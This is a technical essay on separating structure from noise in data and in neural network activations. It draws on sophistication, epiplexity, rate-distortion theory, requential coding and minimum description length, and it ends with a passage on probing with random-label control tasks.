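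Bloem and colleagues reply that adding a time limit makes a universal machine total. They set the limit with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit doesn't affect any program anyone could run. The time-limited machine still has a fixed size and still reaches K(x) for every ordinary string. For some choices of universal machine, this time-limited machine is always the model that determines the sophistication of such strings. In their example of a television broadcast, faces, landscapes and plot twists would all count as remainder. Only information that takes longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack would count as structure.

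Finite sets have the same loophole. One such set contains all outputs of programs of at most K(x) bits that stop within the Ackermann limit. Describing this set requires little more than the number K(x), which takes about log n bits to write down, and the set has at most about 2^K(x) members. The two-part code is therefore within a logarithmic term of the shortest possible for any x whose shortest program stops within the limit. The classes of sets, distributions and total functions all contain a version of this model, so they would agree even if the split were useless. Vitányi nevertheless takes their agreement as evidence that the split is objective.

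Let BB(a) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most a bits. Vereshchagin and Shen show that, up to logarithmic terms, x has an a-bit model whose code is within b bits of the shortest exactly when some program at most b bits longer than K(x) prints x within BB(a) steps. Because BB grows faster than any computable function, a sophistication well above log n means that every near-shortest program for x runs for an extremely long time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the swirls in two mixing fluids don't have such high sophistication, because a computer with enough time could reproduce them from the laws of motion and suitable starting conditions.

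This changes how we should read some of the earlier examples. The 10 bits of structure in the string with 250 ones are themselves only log n. And if every finite set may serve as a model, a minimal sufficient statistic of a body of text need not contain its grammar or common facts, because the time-limited set does just as well with far fewer bits. Pan and colleagues' account of language models, in which the statistic does contain them, therefore needs a narrower class of models.

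The other difficulty, overfitting, comes from the fixed slack c. Changing the universal machine can add a constant to the size of some models and not others, which moves models across the cut-off at K(x) + c. Bloem and colleagues show that some machines add an arbitrarily large constant to every model except the one containing only x. Only that model then falls within the cut-off, so the sophistication of x equals K(x) even if x is random. They say that this affects almost all variants. Coarse sophistication should be an exception. It is the smallest value of 2K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x), so if a change of machine shifts each K by at most d bits, the result shifts by at most 3d. But coarse sophistication is still uninformative, because the time-limited universal model keeps it small for ordinary data too.

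Bloem and colleagues call separating structural from incidental information a lost cause, but they describe their arguments for this wider conclusion as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### Structure about the wrong thing

When the minimal sufficient statistic is large, it mostly specifies roughly where x appears in a list of program outputs, which is not what a scientist would hope for. Suppose we run all programs of at most m bits in parallel and list their outputs as they appear. We never learn when the list is complete, but we can cut it into portions of 2^k strings. If x falls in a portion that gets filled, that portion is a model of x. Specifying the portion's number in the sequence takes about m − k bits, and specifying the position of x inside it takes k more. When m is close to K(x), this total of about m bits is close to the length of the shortest description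 of x. Vereshchagin and Shen's results imply that, up to logarithmic terms, no model of x does better than a suitable portion of such a list.

From the number of the portion, we can tell how far the listing had got when x turned up. This is information about which programs stop and how long they take, and it is the same for any two strings that turn up close together, whatever they look like. Bauwens (2018) makes this precise in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, using the halting sequence, an infinite string whose i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program stops. Bauwens proves that we can use the minimal sufficient statistic of x to determine whether each program up to a certain length stops. That length depends on how long we have to wait for a shortest program for x to finish.

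Bauwens also replies in part that, for infinitely many strings, the minimal sufficient statistic contains a substantial amount of information unrelated to halting. But this barely supports the idea of meaningful structure, since Bauwens describes the extra information as a kind of noise. The extra information also disappears if we relax the definition slightly. With slack that grows more slowly than any repeated logarithm of n, the simplest model is equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence.

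Strong models are meant to exclude such descriptions. Vereshchagin and Shen call a model strong if a short program that stops on every input can compute the set from x. "All strings with 250 ones" passes, because a program can count the ones in any string and return the set of strings with the same count. A portion of the list generally fails, because a program that looks for its input in the list will run forever if the input isn't there.

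For some strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call strange, strong models fall well short of the best unrestricted ones. The condition also doesn't exclude the time-limited universal model, because that set has such a short description that a short program can output it for any input.

### Data without a simple model

Under Kolmogorov's division, every string has a minimal sufficient statistic, but for some strings it is almost as complex as the string itself. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string (α, β)-stochastic if it has a model of at most α bits in which its randomness deficiency is at most β. They prove that if α + 2β is below n by more than a logarithmic term, some n-bit strings are not (α, β)-stochastic. Ignoring that term, there are 1,000-bit strings with no model of 300 bits or less in which their deficiency is 300 bits or less, so a search for a simple adequate explanation of these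 strings must fail.

They reply that we shouldn't expect to meet such data. If we draw a string at random from a distribution P, then P is almost always a good model for it, because large randomness deficiencies are rare. A more elaborate random process is hardly more likely to produce such data. For any randomised algorithm, the probability of producing an n-bit string that is not (α, α)-stochastic is at most 2^−α times a power of n. Leonid Levin's explanation is that non-stochastic strings contain a lot of information about the halting problem, which a random process is very unlikely to produce.

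Deterministic processing doesn't create non-stochastic objects either. If x is stochastic and F is a short program that stops on every input, F(x) is stochastic too. Training code that runs for a set number of steps is such a program, so if the training data and random seed together have a simple adequate model, the trained weights do too. But that model may amount to "whatever this code produces from data of this kind", which is true of the weights but doesn't describe a mechanism.

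This reply also strengthens the underfitting objection. Non-stochastic strings are those whose sophistication stays high when we allow some slack. If they almost never occur, almost all real data has near-zero sophistication, including data in which people see a lot of structure.

### Declaring the class of models

All these difficulties except uncomputability depend on letting any finite set, or any total function, be a model. Vereshchagin and Shen also study classes of models chosen in advance. Such a class must meet some mild conditions. A program must be able to list its members, and smaller sets from the class must cover each larger one without much waste.

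Hamming balls are one class that qualifies. A ball contains every string that differs from a central string in at most r positions, so modeling x with a ball means giving an approximation to x and a limit on the number of errors. This class works as well as any for the string with 250 ones. The ball of radius 250 around the all-zero string has about 2^807 members, compared with 2^806 for the set of strings with exactly 250 ones, and the structure is still about 10 bits.

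Now take a string x whose 250 ones all fall in even positions but are otherwise random. Its best model among all finite sets needs the same 10 bits plus a few for the rule about even positions, and leaves 495 bits to pick out the string. No Hamming ball can express that rule. Each position where x differs from the centre adds about one bit more than necessary, because the ball also allows for differences in odd positions, where x has none. A ball comes within 10 bits of the shortest description only if its centre differs from x in no more than about ten places, and such a centre takes over 400 bits to specify. So the string has about 15 bits of structure relative to finite sets and over 400 relative to Hamming balls.

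Much of the theory still holds under the restriction. Vereshchagin and Shen show that within a class of this kind, the model with the shortest two-part code at a given complexity is still, up to logarithmic terms, about as good a fit as the class allows. We lose universality and some precision. The theorem about which curves can occur now holds only to within about √(n log n) bits, which for a million-bit string is roughly 4,500 bits, up to a constant, instead of 20. A restriction also helps with the universal model only if it excludes that model, as restricting the class to Hamming balls does. Limiting the models' computing time also excludes it.

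Practical methods already work like this. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) notes that estimates of sophistication are sensitive to what we accept as an adequate model, and that practitioners fall back on minimum description length or on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for each parameter it fits. Vitányi similarly argues that in lossy compression, the way we measure error is a choice about which aspects of the data are relevant. For example, a sound file can drop inaudible frequencies because someone has decided that they don't matter.

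A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also limited to a class of models, in which each activation is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. If the activations contain a regularity that such sums can't express compactly, the SAE has to leave it in the residual or use many latents to approximate it. Similarly, a Hamming ball needs over 400 bits to make up for lacking one short rule about even positions.

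## Is there any noise in the activations of a deterministic network?

A network's activations depend only on its weights and input, so anyone who has both can recompute every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Kolmogorov's division counts the bits left over after the structure as noise, but it isn't obvious what those bits could be for activations.

### An exact code for every activation

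GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Suppose we want to record all its activations on a billion tokens of text. We can store the weights and the text, then run the network to get every activation in every layer. At 16 bits each, the weights take 1.98 billion bits, or about 2 bits per token of text. Each input token takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so the total is about 17.6 bits per token.

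A code based on an SAE is much longer. In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed judging SAEs by description length and arrived at about 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2's activations. That is 80 times as long, and it still leaves a reconstruction error. The SAE does achieve some compression, since storing a single layer's 768 activations at 16 bits each would take 12,288 bits per token. But it has to describe the activations without the program that produced them.

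The weights take 1.98 billion bits however much text we record, so the comparison depends on the amount of text. For a thousand tokens, that is far too many bits. Beyond about 1.4 million tokens, the network's code is shorter, even if we don't count the bits for the SAE's dictionary. The figure of 15.6 bits per token is also an overestimate, because the code already contains a language model that could compress the text.

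The weights and the text play the same role as the laws of motion and the starting conditions did for the simulated gas. A copy of the network, unlike a string copied out in full, gives a short code, because the weights are far shorter than the activations they generate. But a copy of the network should score zero as an explanation, so the shortest code for the activations can't be the explanation we want.

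We can reintroduce noise, or something like it, in three main ways. We can replace it with a tolerance that the researcher chooses. We can count as noise whatever would have been different with other data or another training run. Or we can count as noise whatever an observer with limited computing power cannot predict.

### Choosing a tolerance

A known network has no aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the system itself rather than gaps in our knowledge of it. Building on this point, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that when we know the network exactly, we don't have to add the two parts of a two-part code together. We can instead decide how much error is acceptable, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

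Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, studies this trade. The rate is the number of bits in a description, and the distortion is its average error. The function R(D) gives the lowest rate at which the average error is at most D. For independent numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per number.

D/σ² is the share of the variance that the description leaves unexplained. Explaining 90% of the variance takes 1.66 bits per number, 99% takes 3.32 and 99.9% takes 4.98. Each tenfold reduction in unexplained variance takes another 1.66 bits, so no point on the curve separates signal from noise. Activations aren't independent draws from a normal distribution, and their curve may well bend at a point where extra detail suddenly takes many more bits. But the theory doesn't guarantee a bend, so whoever will use the explanation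 has to choose the tolerance.

In interpretability, the rate is the complexity of the explanation. GPT-2's own weights are at one end of the curve, with no error and a complexity of 1.98 billion bits. Simpler explanations become acceptable as the tolerance for error grows. This resolves the puzzle, because nobody needs to claim that what an explanation leaves out is random.

Choosing a tolerance that means the same thing for different networks is hard, though. In *Dmitry’s Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. As an extreme case, he notes that statistics on sequences of up to three or four words account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. If the tolerance were a share of this difference, a table of these statistics could pass as an explanation of the whole model.

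A similar problem arises when we compare outputs directly. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average number of extra bits we need to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that the same KL divergence probably means far more internal structure has been destroyed in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If we destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still predict the most common tokens roughly correctly. This is a conjecture, but it fits the example of word sequences, since common, easy predictions make up most of an average.

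Gauderis and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the tolerance to every component the explanation covers, as well as to the final output. The researcher still has to choose how to measure error and how much to allow. A missed mechanism and accumulated rounding errors can have equally large effects, so we can't tell from a tolerance alone which of them an explanation has left out.

### What could have come out differently

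A recorded series of coin tosses is as fixed as a network's activations, but we still call it noise because the coin could have landed differently. Training could also have produced different weights, so we can treat a trained network as one draw from the networks that the same procedure could have produced.

Dmitry describes several sources of this variation. The training text depends on accidents in its writers' lives. For example, a mosquito bite might remind a writer of a hiking trip and make the next paragraph more wistful. The training set is also only a finite sample of the text that might have existed. The starting weights and the choice of batches, the groups of examples used for each update, add more accidental variation. A network can also often only approximate the function that an idealised account attributes to it.

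On this view, the 1.98 billion bits of GPT-2's weights mix structure with noise, even though we need all of them to reproduce the activations exactly. In the modular addition network, for example, the rotation counts as structure and the choice of frequencies as noise. This definition has an advantage over a tolerance because we can check whether a detail is accidental by retraining the network.

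If we change only the random seed between training runs, the effects of the shared architecture and training set remain in every run. Some of these effects may turn out to be accidental if we also change the architecture, so what we should vary depends on which networks the explanation is meant to cover.

Memorised text is a harder case. A network with spare capacity can memorise individual training examples, and testing on fresh inputs will reveal a circuit that does only this. But if fans have copied a quotation from an obscure piece of fiction a few dozen times across the web, it will probably appear in both the training and test text, so a circuit that memorises it will improve predictions on fresh data. Retraining on similar text may well produce another such circuit. The circuit is therefore structure by the test of variation, although most people would rank it far below a circuit for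 facts about Paris. For this reason, Dmitry treats memorisation and generalisation as two ends of a spectrum with no sharp line between them.

Approximation error doesn't fit the definition well either. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network made only of these units and linear layers computes functions made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate a cosine, however long it trains. Some of this error will recur in every retrained copy. We can call this error noise only by comparing the network with an ideal cosine, which assumes that the cosine is the right explanation.

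### What an observer can't predict

Even the randomness in training is normally pseudorandom. The library JAX, for example, generates it by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the sequence, though without the seed a good generator's output is indistinguishable in practice from coin tosses.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores this difference, because it allows unlimited time to find and run the shortest program. Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to take computing limits into account. They consider only programs P that, within T steps, can both compute the probability of any possible dataset and draw a sample from the distribution. For a random dataset X, the best such program P\* is the one that minimises

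|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is an average over possible datasets. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts of the minimum are

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P\*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with budget T can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer. Like sophistication, epiplexity is near zero both for uniformly random bits and for simple repeating patterns.

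Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to sophistication isn't enough, because a small interpreter with a built-in timeout then makes every string appear to have little structure, much as the time-limited universal model did. Epiplexity avoids this because it requires a model to compute the probability of the data. To do that, a timed interpreter would have to add up the contributions of all the programs that print the data, which takes far too long.

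The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* illustrates the effect of the time limit using the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A very short program can generate them all by checking every possible string. With unlimited time, that program is an excellent model, so mathematics appears to contain almost no structure. With a realistic time limit, a good model probably needs to be a longer program that stores reusable pieces of mathematics.

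### Pseudorandom data counts as noise

The main theorem about pseudorandom generators concerns a generator G that expands a seed of k random bits into n bits. Let ε be its largest advantage, meaning the greatest difference that any efficient test can find between the generator's output and truly random bits. For observers whose running time grows only as a power of n,

H(G(seed)) ≥ n − 2 − nε

S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

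where c is a constant. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits and no efficient test has an advantage above one in a billion. The Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and the Kolmogorov complexity is little more. But the time-bounded entropy is within about 2 bits of a million, and the epiplexity is close to a constant.

The proof shows that if a fast model P could compress the generator's output substantially, we could use P to break the generator. We would test an n-bit string by checking whether P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which would save at least t bits. Probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output can pass only slightly more often, or we would have an efficient test with an advantage above ε. Summing over t shows that P saves at most about 1 +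 nε bits on average. The total code, including the model, needs at most about n bits for any dataset, so the model can take up very few of them.

If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe but haven't proved, the theorem shows that a deterministic process can produce data that an observer with limited computing power has to treat as noise. The GPT-2 calculation seemed to exclude this possibility.

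The corresponding guarantee for structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, there are random datasets whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, and log₂ n is only about 40 for a trillion bits. The proof uses pairs made of a random input and the output of a pseudorandom function with a secret key. A program that contains the key predicts every output. Any program without the key does well for only a tiny share of possible keys, and there are too few short programs to cover every key, so some key must require a longer program, though the proof doesn't identify which. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth falls far short of what they see in natural data, so the case that real data has high epiplexity rests on estimates.

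### Measuring how much a model has learned

Nobody can search through all programs, so the estimates use trained neural networks as models. It is better to describe the training process and let the receiver repeat it than to count the bits in the weights. That count would be misleading because a billion-weight network trained on a few examples has learned very little.

Prequential coding does this by sending the training data. Sender and receiver start with identical networks. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's current predictions, then both train on that batch and move on to the next. If P_i is the network before batch Z_i, each batch costs log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) bits, which is its loss. The total code reproduces the data as well as the trained network, so researchers subtract the cost of encoding the same data with the final network P_M:

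estimated model length = Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages 5 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 4, the estimate is a million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls immediately.

This estimate is convenient but not rigorous. Each of the two totals is only an upper bound on the shortest possible code, so their difference need not be an upper bound on anything. A program of the estimated length also may not run within the time limit.

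*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a proper code for a model. The code uses a teacher network, usually trained on real data, and a student network that trains on text it generates itself. At each step, the sender and receiver use a shared seed to produce the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student. The sender picks a candidate so that the choice follows the teacher's distribution, and transmits only that candidate's number. The sender and receiver then each train their copy of the student on that batch, so the receiver never needs the teacher.

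The message takes at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits on average, where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution Q from the student's distribution P. For a KL of 1,000 bits, that is about 1,025 bits. When the two networks agree, the message takes only a few bits, even if the batch contains a million unpredictable tokens. The total therefore measures what the student still had to learn from the teacher and excludes the randomness of the text.

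Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on networks with 100 million weights, trained on two billion tokens of text or images. The full prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the weights uncompressed at 32 bits each. The requential code took less than 4 bits per weight, or under 400 million bits. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, which supports their argument that the number of weights is a poor measure of what a network has learned.

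Researchers can calculate the code length by sampling from the teacher and adding up the divergences, without sending anything. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Actually encoding a model can be far slower, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. The code length also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot, so it probably overestimates how much information the final model contains.

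For compute-optimal language models, which balance model size against the amount of training text, Qiu and colleagues report a rate near 1 bit per weight. If GPT-2 small compressed equally well, its contribution to the earlier calculation would fall from about 2 bits per token to about 0.12. But the code would reproduce a student model with similar predictions rather than GPT-2 itself. It isn't designed to preserve GPT-2's activations, so it can't replace the weights in an exact code for those activations.

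### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
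|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Near maximum | Near zero |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Medium | High |

All three rules are tiny deterministic programs that take the same amount of work to run. The training loss barely moved for rule 30, but it kept falling slowly for rule 54 as the models learned more.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final state directly with one that generated the intermediate states first. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly gave the shorter total code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. An observer without enough computation to run a simple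 rule may therefore need a longer program than one who has enough.

Hiding information can have a similar effect. In another experiment, a model was given a sequence generated from random transition probabilities between eight symbols, along with some of those probabilities. It had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no estimation. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the model saw some of the probabilities than when it saw all or none of them.

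The order of the data also matters. The researchers wrote out chess games either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and with enough computation the board-first order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the board-first order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With little computation, the difference in epiplexity disappeared, perhaps because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

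For natural data, requential estimates of epiplexity at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations were highest for text, followed by chess games and then small images. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, and more than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable information in text than in images, and very little in random or repetitive strings.

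The estimates also depend on the size of the dataset, so English text has no single "amount of structure", even for one type of model. Using published formulas for how loss falls with training data, Finzi and colleagues derived that, with unlimited computation, the prequential estimate grows as D^(1−β) for a dataset of D tokens, where β measures how quickly the loss falls. If β were 0.3, doubling the dataset would raise the estimate by about 62%.

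These experiments show that the estimates match many intuitions about which data is rich in structure. The experiments are weaker evidence that epiplexity causes better learning. One method for selecting training text raised both epiplexity and performance on new tasks, but it also changed the data in other ways. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, regardless of what that structure is about, so high epiplexity can't guarantee good results on any particular task.

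### Back to the activations

Applying epiplexity to GPT-2 means finding the best program that predicts the activations from the text within a time limit, and the result depends heavily on that limit. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, or roughly 248 million for GPT-2 small. If the limit allows this, a program containing the weights predicts every activation perfectly. The time-bounded entropy is then at most about 2 bits per token, since the best program and the data encoded with it can't together be longer than the program containing the weights. If the observer already has the weights, the program is just an instruction to run the network. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point about simulated markets, whose price histories can contain a lot of structure for a learner to discover, though that structure can collapse once the learner has the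 simulator's code.

Interpretability researchers usually have the weights and can run the network. With those resources, the activations contain no noise and nothing left to learn, so limiting computation solves the puzzle only if the limit allows much less computation than running the network takes. A limit that low makes sense because a person reading an explanation can't carry out 248 million operations per token. Noise would then be whatever no short, fast program can predict. The result for rule 54 suggests that the best explanation under such a limit could be longer than an exact description of the network, and that the division between structure and noise would change if the reader had more time.

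Nobody appears to have published a measurement of epiplexity for a language model's activations, or for an explanation of them. The nearest application is to image representations. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, study a fast substitute for epiplexity that others had proposed. It passes an image through a fixed random function and fits a linear map from the result to the representation that a trainable network produces. The score is

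½ Σ log₂(1 + η s_j²)

where the s_j are the strengths of the linear map in its separate directions and η sets the resolution. Suppose η is 1 and the squared strengths add up to 2. If one direction has all the strength, the score is 0.79 bits, but if two directions share it equally, the score is 1 bit. For a fixed total strength, the score is highest when all directions are equally strong.

Vivekananda and colleagues prove that this substitute can be seriously misleading. They construct two representations with identical scores and identical spreads of variance. A linear classifier can read the correct label from one every time but can do no better than chance with the other. This flaw in the substitute doesn't refute epiplexity itself. It does have the same source as Finzi and colleagues' warning about particular tasks, because you can't tell from a total which features make it up.

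They also trained networks on ImageNet. When the random function received masked pieces of each image instead of the whole image, classification accuracy rose from 3.19% to 7.02%. A different objective, which rewarded predictability directly, produced a representation that was much easier to predict. It reduced prediction error on new images by 83.5%, compared with 18.6% for the masked-image network, but its classification accuracy was only 3.30%. All the accuracies are very low, and each method had only two training runs, so the ranking could change with longer training. If the same is true of a language model's activations, the part that is easiest to predict may not be the part that matters most for the model's behaviour.

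## How does minimum description length decide when added detail has stopped paying?

Kolmogorov's structure function can't be computed, and because it allows any finite set as a model, structure can be left in the remainder. Minimum description length, or MDL, keeps the two-part code but limits the models to a class the user declares in advance. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, partly inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper on complexity. Its rule is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of model plus data. The drawback, Grünwald explains, is that if the description language is simple enough for us to find the shortest description, there will always be some regular data it can't compress.

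### The price of a parameter

Most statistical models have adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. In a two-part code, the parameters come first, followed by the data.

The length of the first part depends on how precisely we state the parameters. A sample of n points typically determines a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so any further digits would describe accidents of the sample. That leaves about √n values worth distinguishing, and naming one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. A model with k parameters therefore costs about

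(k/2) log₂ n bits.

For the string of 10,000 bits with 2,000 ones, stating the exact number of ones took about 14 bits. Stating the proportion to the nearest hundredth takes 6.6 bits, and rounding lengthens the second part by about one bit at most.

In this code, noise is whatever remains in the second part, including any regularity that the model class can't express. The user chooses both the class and the code for the hypotheses, which is a weakness of this early version. A code can give any favoured hypothesis a short codeword, so two researchers can get different answers from the same data. With enough data, the choice of code matters less. For a wide variety of models, any fixed code will eventually lead to the true source if the class contains it. But Grünwald shows that a code redesigned for each sample size can lead to a model that merely reproduces the sample, however large the sample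 is.

### One code for a whole model

Rissanen's later version, which he completed in 1996, doesn't state the parameters at all. It uses a single code for the whole family of distributions, such as all coins of any bias. Let θ̂(x) be the parameters that give the data x the highest probability. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution is

P_NML(x) = P(x|θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y|θ̂(y))

where the sum runs over every possible dataset y of the same size.

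Two coin tosses can produce four sequences. The coin that best fits two heads always lands heads, so it gives that sequence a probability of 1. A coin that always lands tails does the same for two tails. For one head and one tail, the best coin is fair and gives each order a probability of ¼. These four probabilities add up to 2.5, so they can't form a single distribution. Dividing each by 2.5 gives a distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Encoding any sequence with this distribution takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32, bits more than encoding it with the coin that fits it best. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess, because raising the probability of one sequence means lowering that of another.

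This excess is the parametric complexity of the model. For 10,000 tosses it is about 7 bits, close to the number of bits the two-part code uses to encode one parameter. We can read it as the logarithm of the number of distributions we can distinguish with a sample of this size, which here is about 125 coins with different biases.

Under NML, the parametric complexity counts as structure, and the log₂(1/P(x|θ̂(x))) bits needed with the best-fitting parameters count as noise. The amount of structure depends only on the model and the sample size, so every sequence of 10,000 tosses has the same 7 bits of structure under the coin model, even one that a fair coin would describe equally well. To tell whether the adjustable bias is worth having, we have to compare the total number of bits with that of a model without it.

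Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that the main MDL codes, including prequential coding, all add about (k/2) log₂ n bits to the description length for well-behaved models with k parameters and sample size n. The codes differ in a further term that doesn't grow with n but can matter in small samples. Grünwald gives the example of Fechner's and Stevens' laws, two-parameter models from psychology that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better 67% of the time, because it can fit more patterns. The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code penalizes Stevens' law more for this flexibility, which counting parameters would miss.

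NML removes the arbitrary code for hypotheses, but the user still has to make some choices. For many models the sum in the formula is infinite, even for a bell curve with an unknown mean, since the data could lie anywhere on the number line. The usual remedy is to multiply each P(x|θ) by a weight v(θ), called a luckiness function. If the best parameters for the data have a high weight, the user is lucky and gets good results from a small sample. Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that the choice of weight often has a subjective element, and *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) notes that a model's measured complexity varies with this choice. The user also decides how to divide a large class into simpler and more complex models.

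MDL has a more serious problem when every model in the class is wrong. Grünwald and Roos describe cases, including some in ordinary linear regression, where MDL selects a poor model even from quite large samples, although the class contains a much better one. Candidate explanations of a network are normally all wrong in this sense, because nobody expects activations to be exact sums of a few directions plus Gaussian noise.

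### Ten directions or twenty

The figures in this invented example are calculated rather than measured. Suppose we have 10,000 samples of 100-dimensional activations. Ten perpendicular directions carry a signal, and the activations have a variance of 11 along each of them. The other 90 directions contain only noise, with a variance of 1 along each. The total variance is 110 + 90 = 200.

A model that finds the ten signal directions explains 110/200, or 55%, of the variance. In a finite sample, the noise varies slightly more in some directions than in others, so if we let the model fit ten more directions, the ten it adds are those where the noise varies most. Their average variance in the sample is about 1.155, which raises explained variance to about 61%.

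Testing on fresh samples barely helps. The variance along the ten new directions falls back to 1, which is what any other extra directions would have. Together the ten still make up 5% of the total, so explained variance only drops to 60%.

To apply MDL, we need a model that assigns probabilities. We can use a bell curve in 100 dimensions with a separate variance along each fitted direction and one shared variance for all the rest. With ten directions, the shared variance is about 1. With twenty, the other 80 directions have an average variance of about 0.9806, and the code for the data becomes shorter by

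(10,000/2) × (−10 log₂ 1.155 − 80 log₂ 0.9806) ≈ 900 bits.

Describing the eleventh direction and its variance takes 90 numbers. Each later direction takes one fewer, because it has to be perpendicular to those before it, so the ten new directions take 855 numbers in all. At ½ log₂ 10,000 = 6.64 bits each, these numbers add about 5,700 bits to the model but save only 900 bits in describing the data, so by MDL we should stop at ten directions. Leaving out one of the ten signal directions would shorten the model by about 600 bits but lengthen the description of the data by about 51,000.

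The penalty of 6.64 bits per parameter is approximate. Plain NML isn't defined for this model because the sum is infinite, so an exact figure would depend on the luckiness function. But the extra directions shorten the encoding by only about 1.1 bits per parameter, so a moderate change in the penalty wouldn't alter the decision. The choice of ten directions also holds on fresh data. The twenty-direction model would need about 800 more bits than the ten-direction model to encode another 10,000 samples, even though it explains more of their variance.

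### With enough data, almost everything pays

The number of bits needed to describe a parameter grows with log n, while the number saved by capturing a real regularity grows in proportion to n. Suppose one of the 90 noise directions has a true variance of 1.01 instead of 1. Over 10,000 samples, modeling this excess saves about 0.35 bits, far less than the 600 bits needed to describe the direction. Over a billion samples, it saves about 35,000 bits, while describing the direction takes about 1,350. Including the direction starts to shorten the total description at a little over 30 million samples, although its excess variance is only 0.005% of the total.

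With a billion tokens, a modest amount of text for a language model, each parameter takes about 15 bits to describe. Adding one therefore shortens the total description if it saves more than 15 billionths of a bit per token. Almost any quirk that a network repeats will meet this threshold.

Grünwald treats this growth as a normal feature of MDL. If the data follow the curve y = eˣ plus noise, and the models are polynomials, the degree of the chosen polynomial keeps rising as the sample grows. Each added term describes a real feature of the curve, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But MDL never selects the short description "eˣ", because the class contains only polynomials. An explanation of a network in terms of the wrong parts could likewise keep growing with the sample.

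MDL therefore controls overfitting to the sampled inputs but not overfitting to a single training run. In the network that adds modulo 113, specifying the five frequencies takes 22 bits once and shortens the description of the activations on every input. Practical codes usually encode each input separately given the model, so anything constant across inputs has to go into the model. The frequencies then count as structure, although they are an accident of one training run. MDL could detect this only if the data came from many retrained networks, because a model with fixed frequencies would fit most of them badly.

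### Random labels as a control

Interpretability researchers first made substantial use of MDL in work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the network represents the property, or that the probe has learned the task for itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison to separate what a representation encodes from what a probe memorises. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

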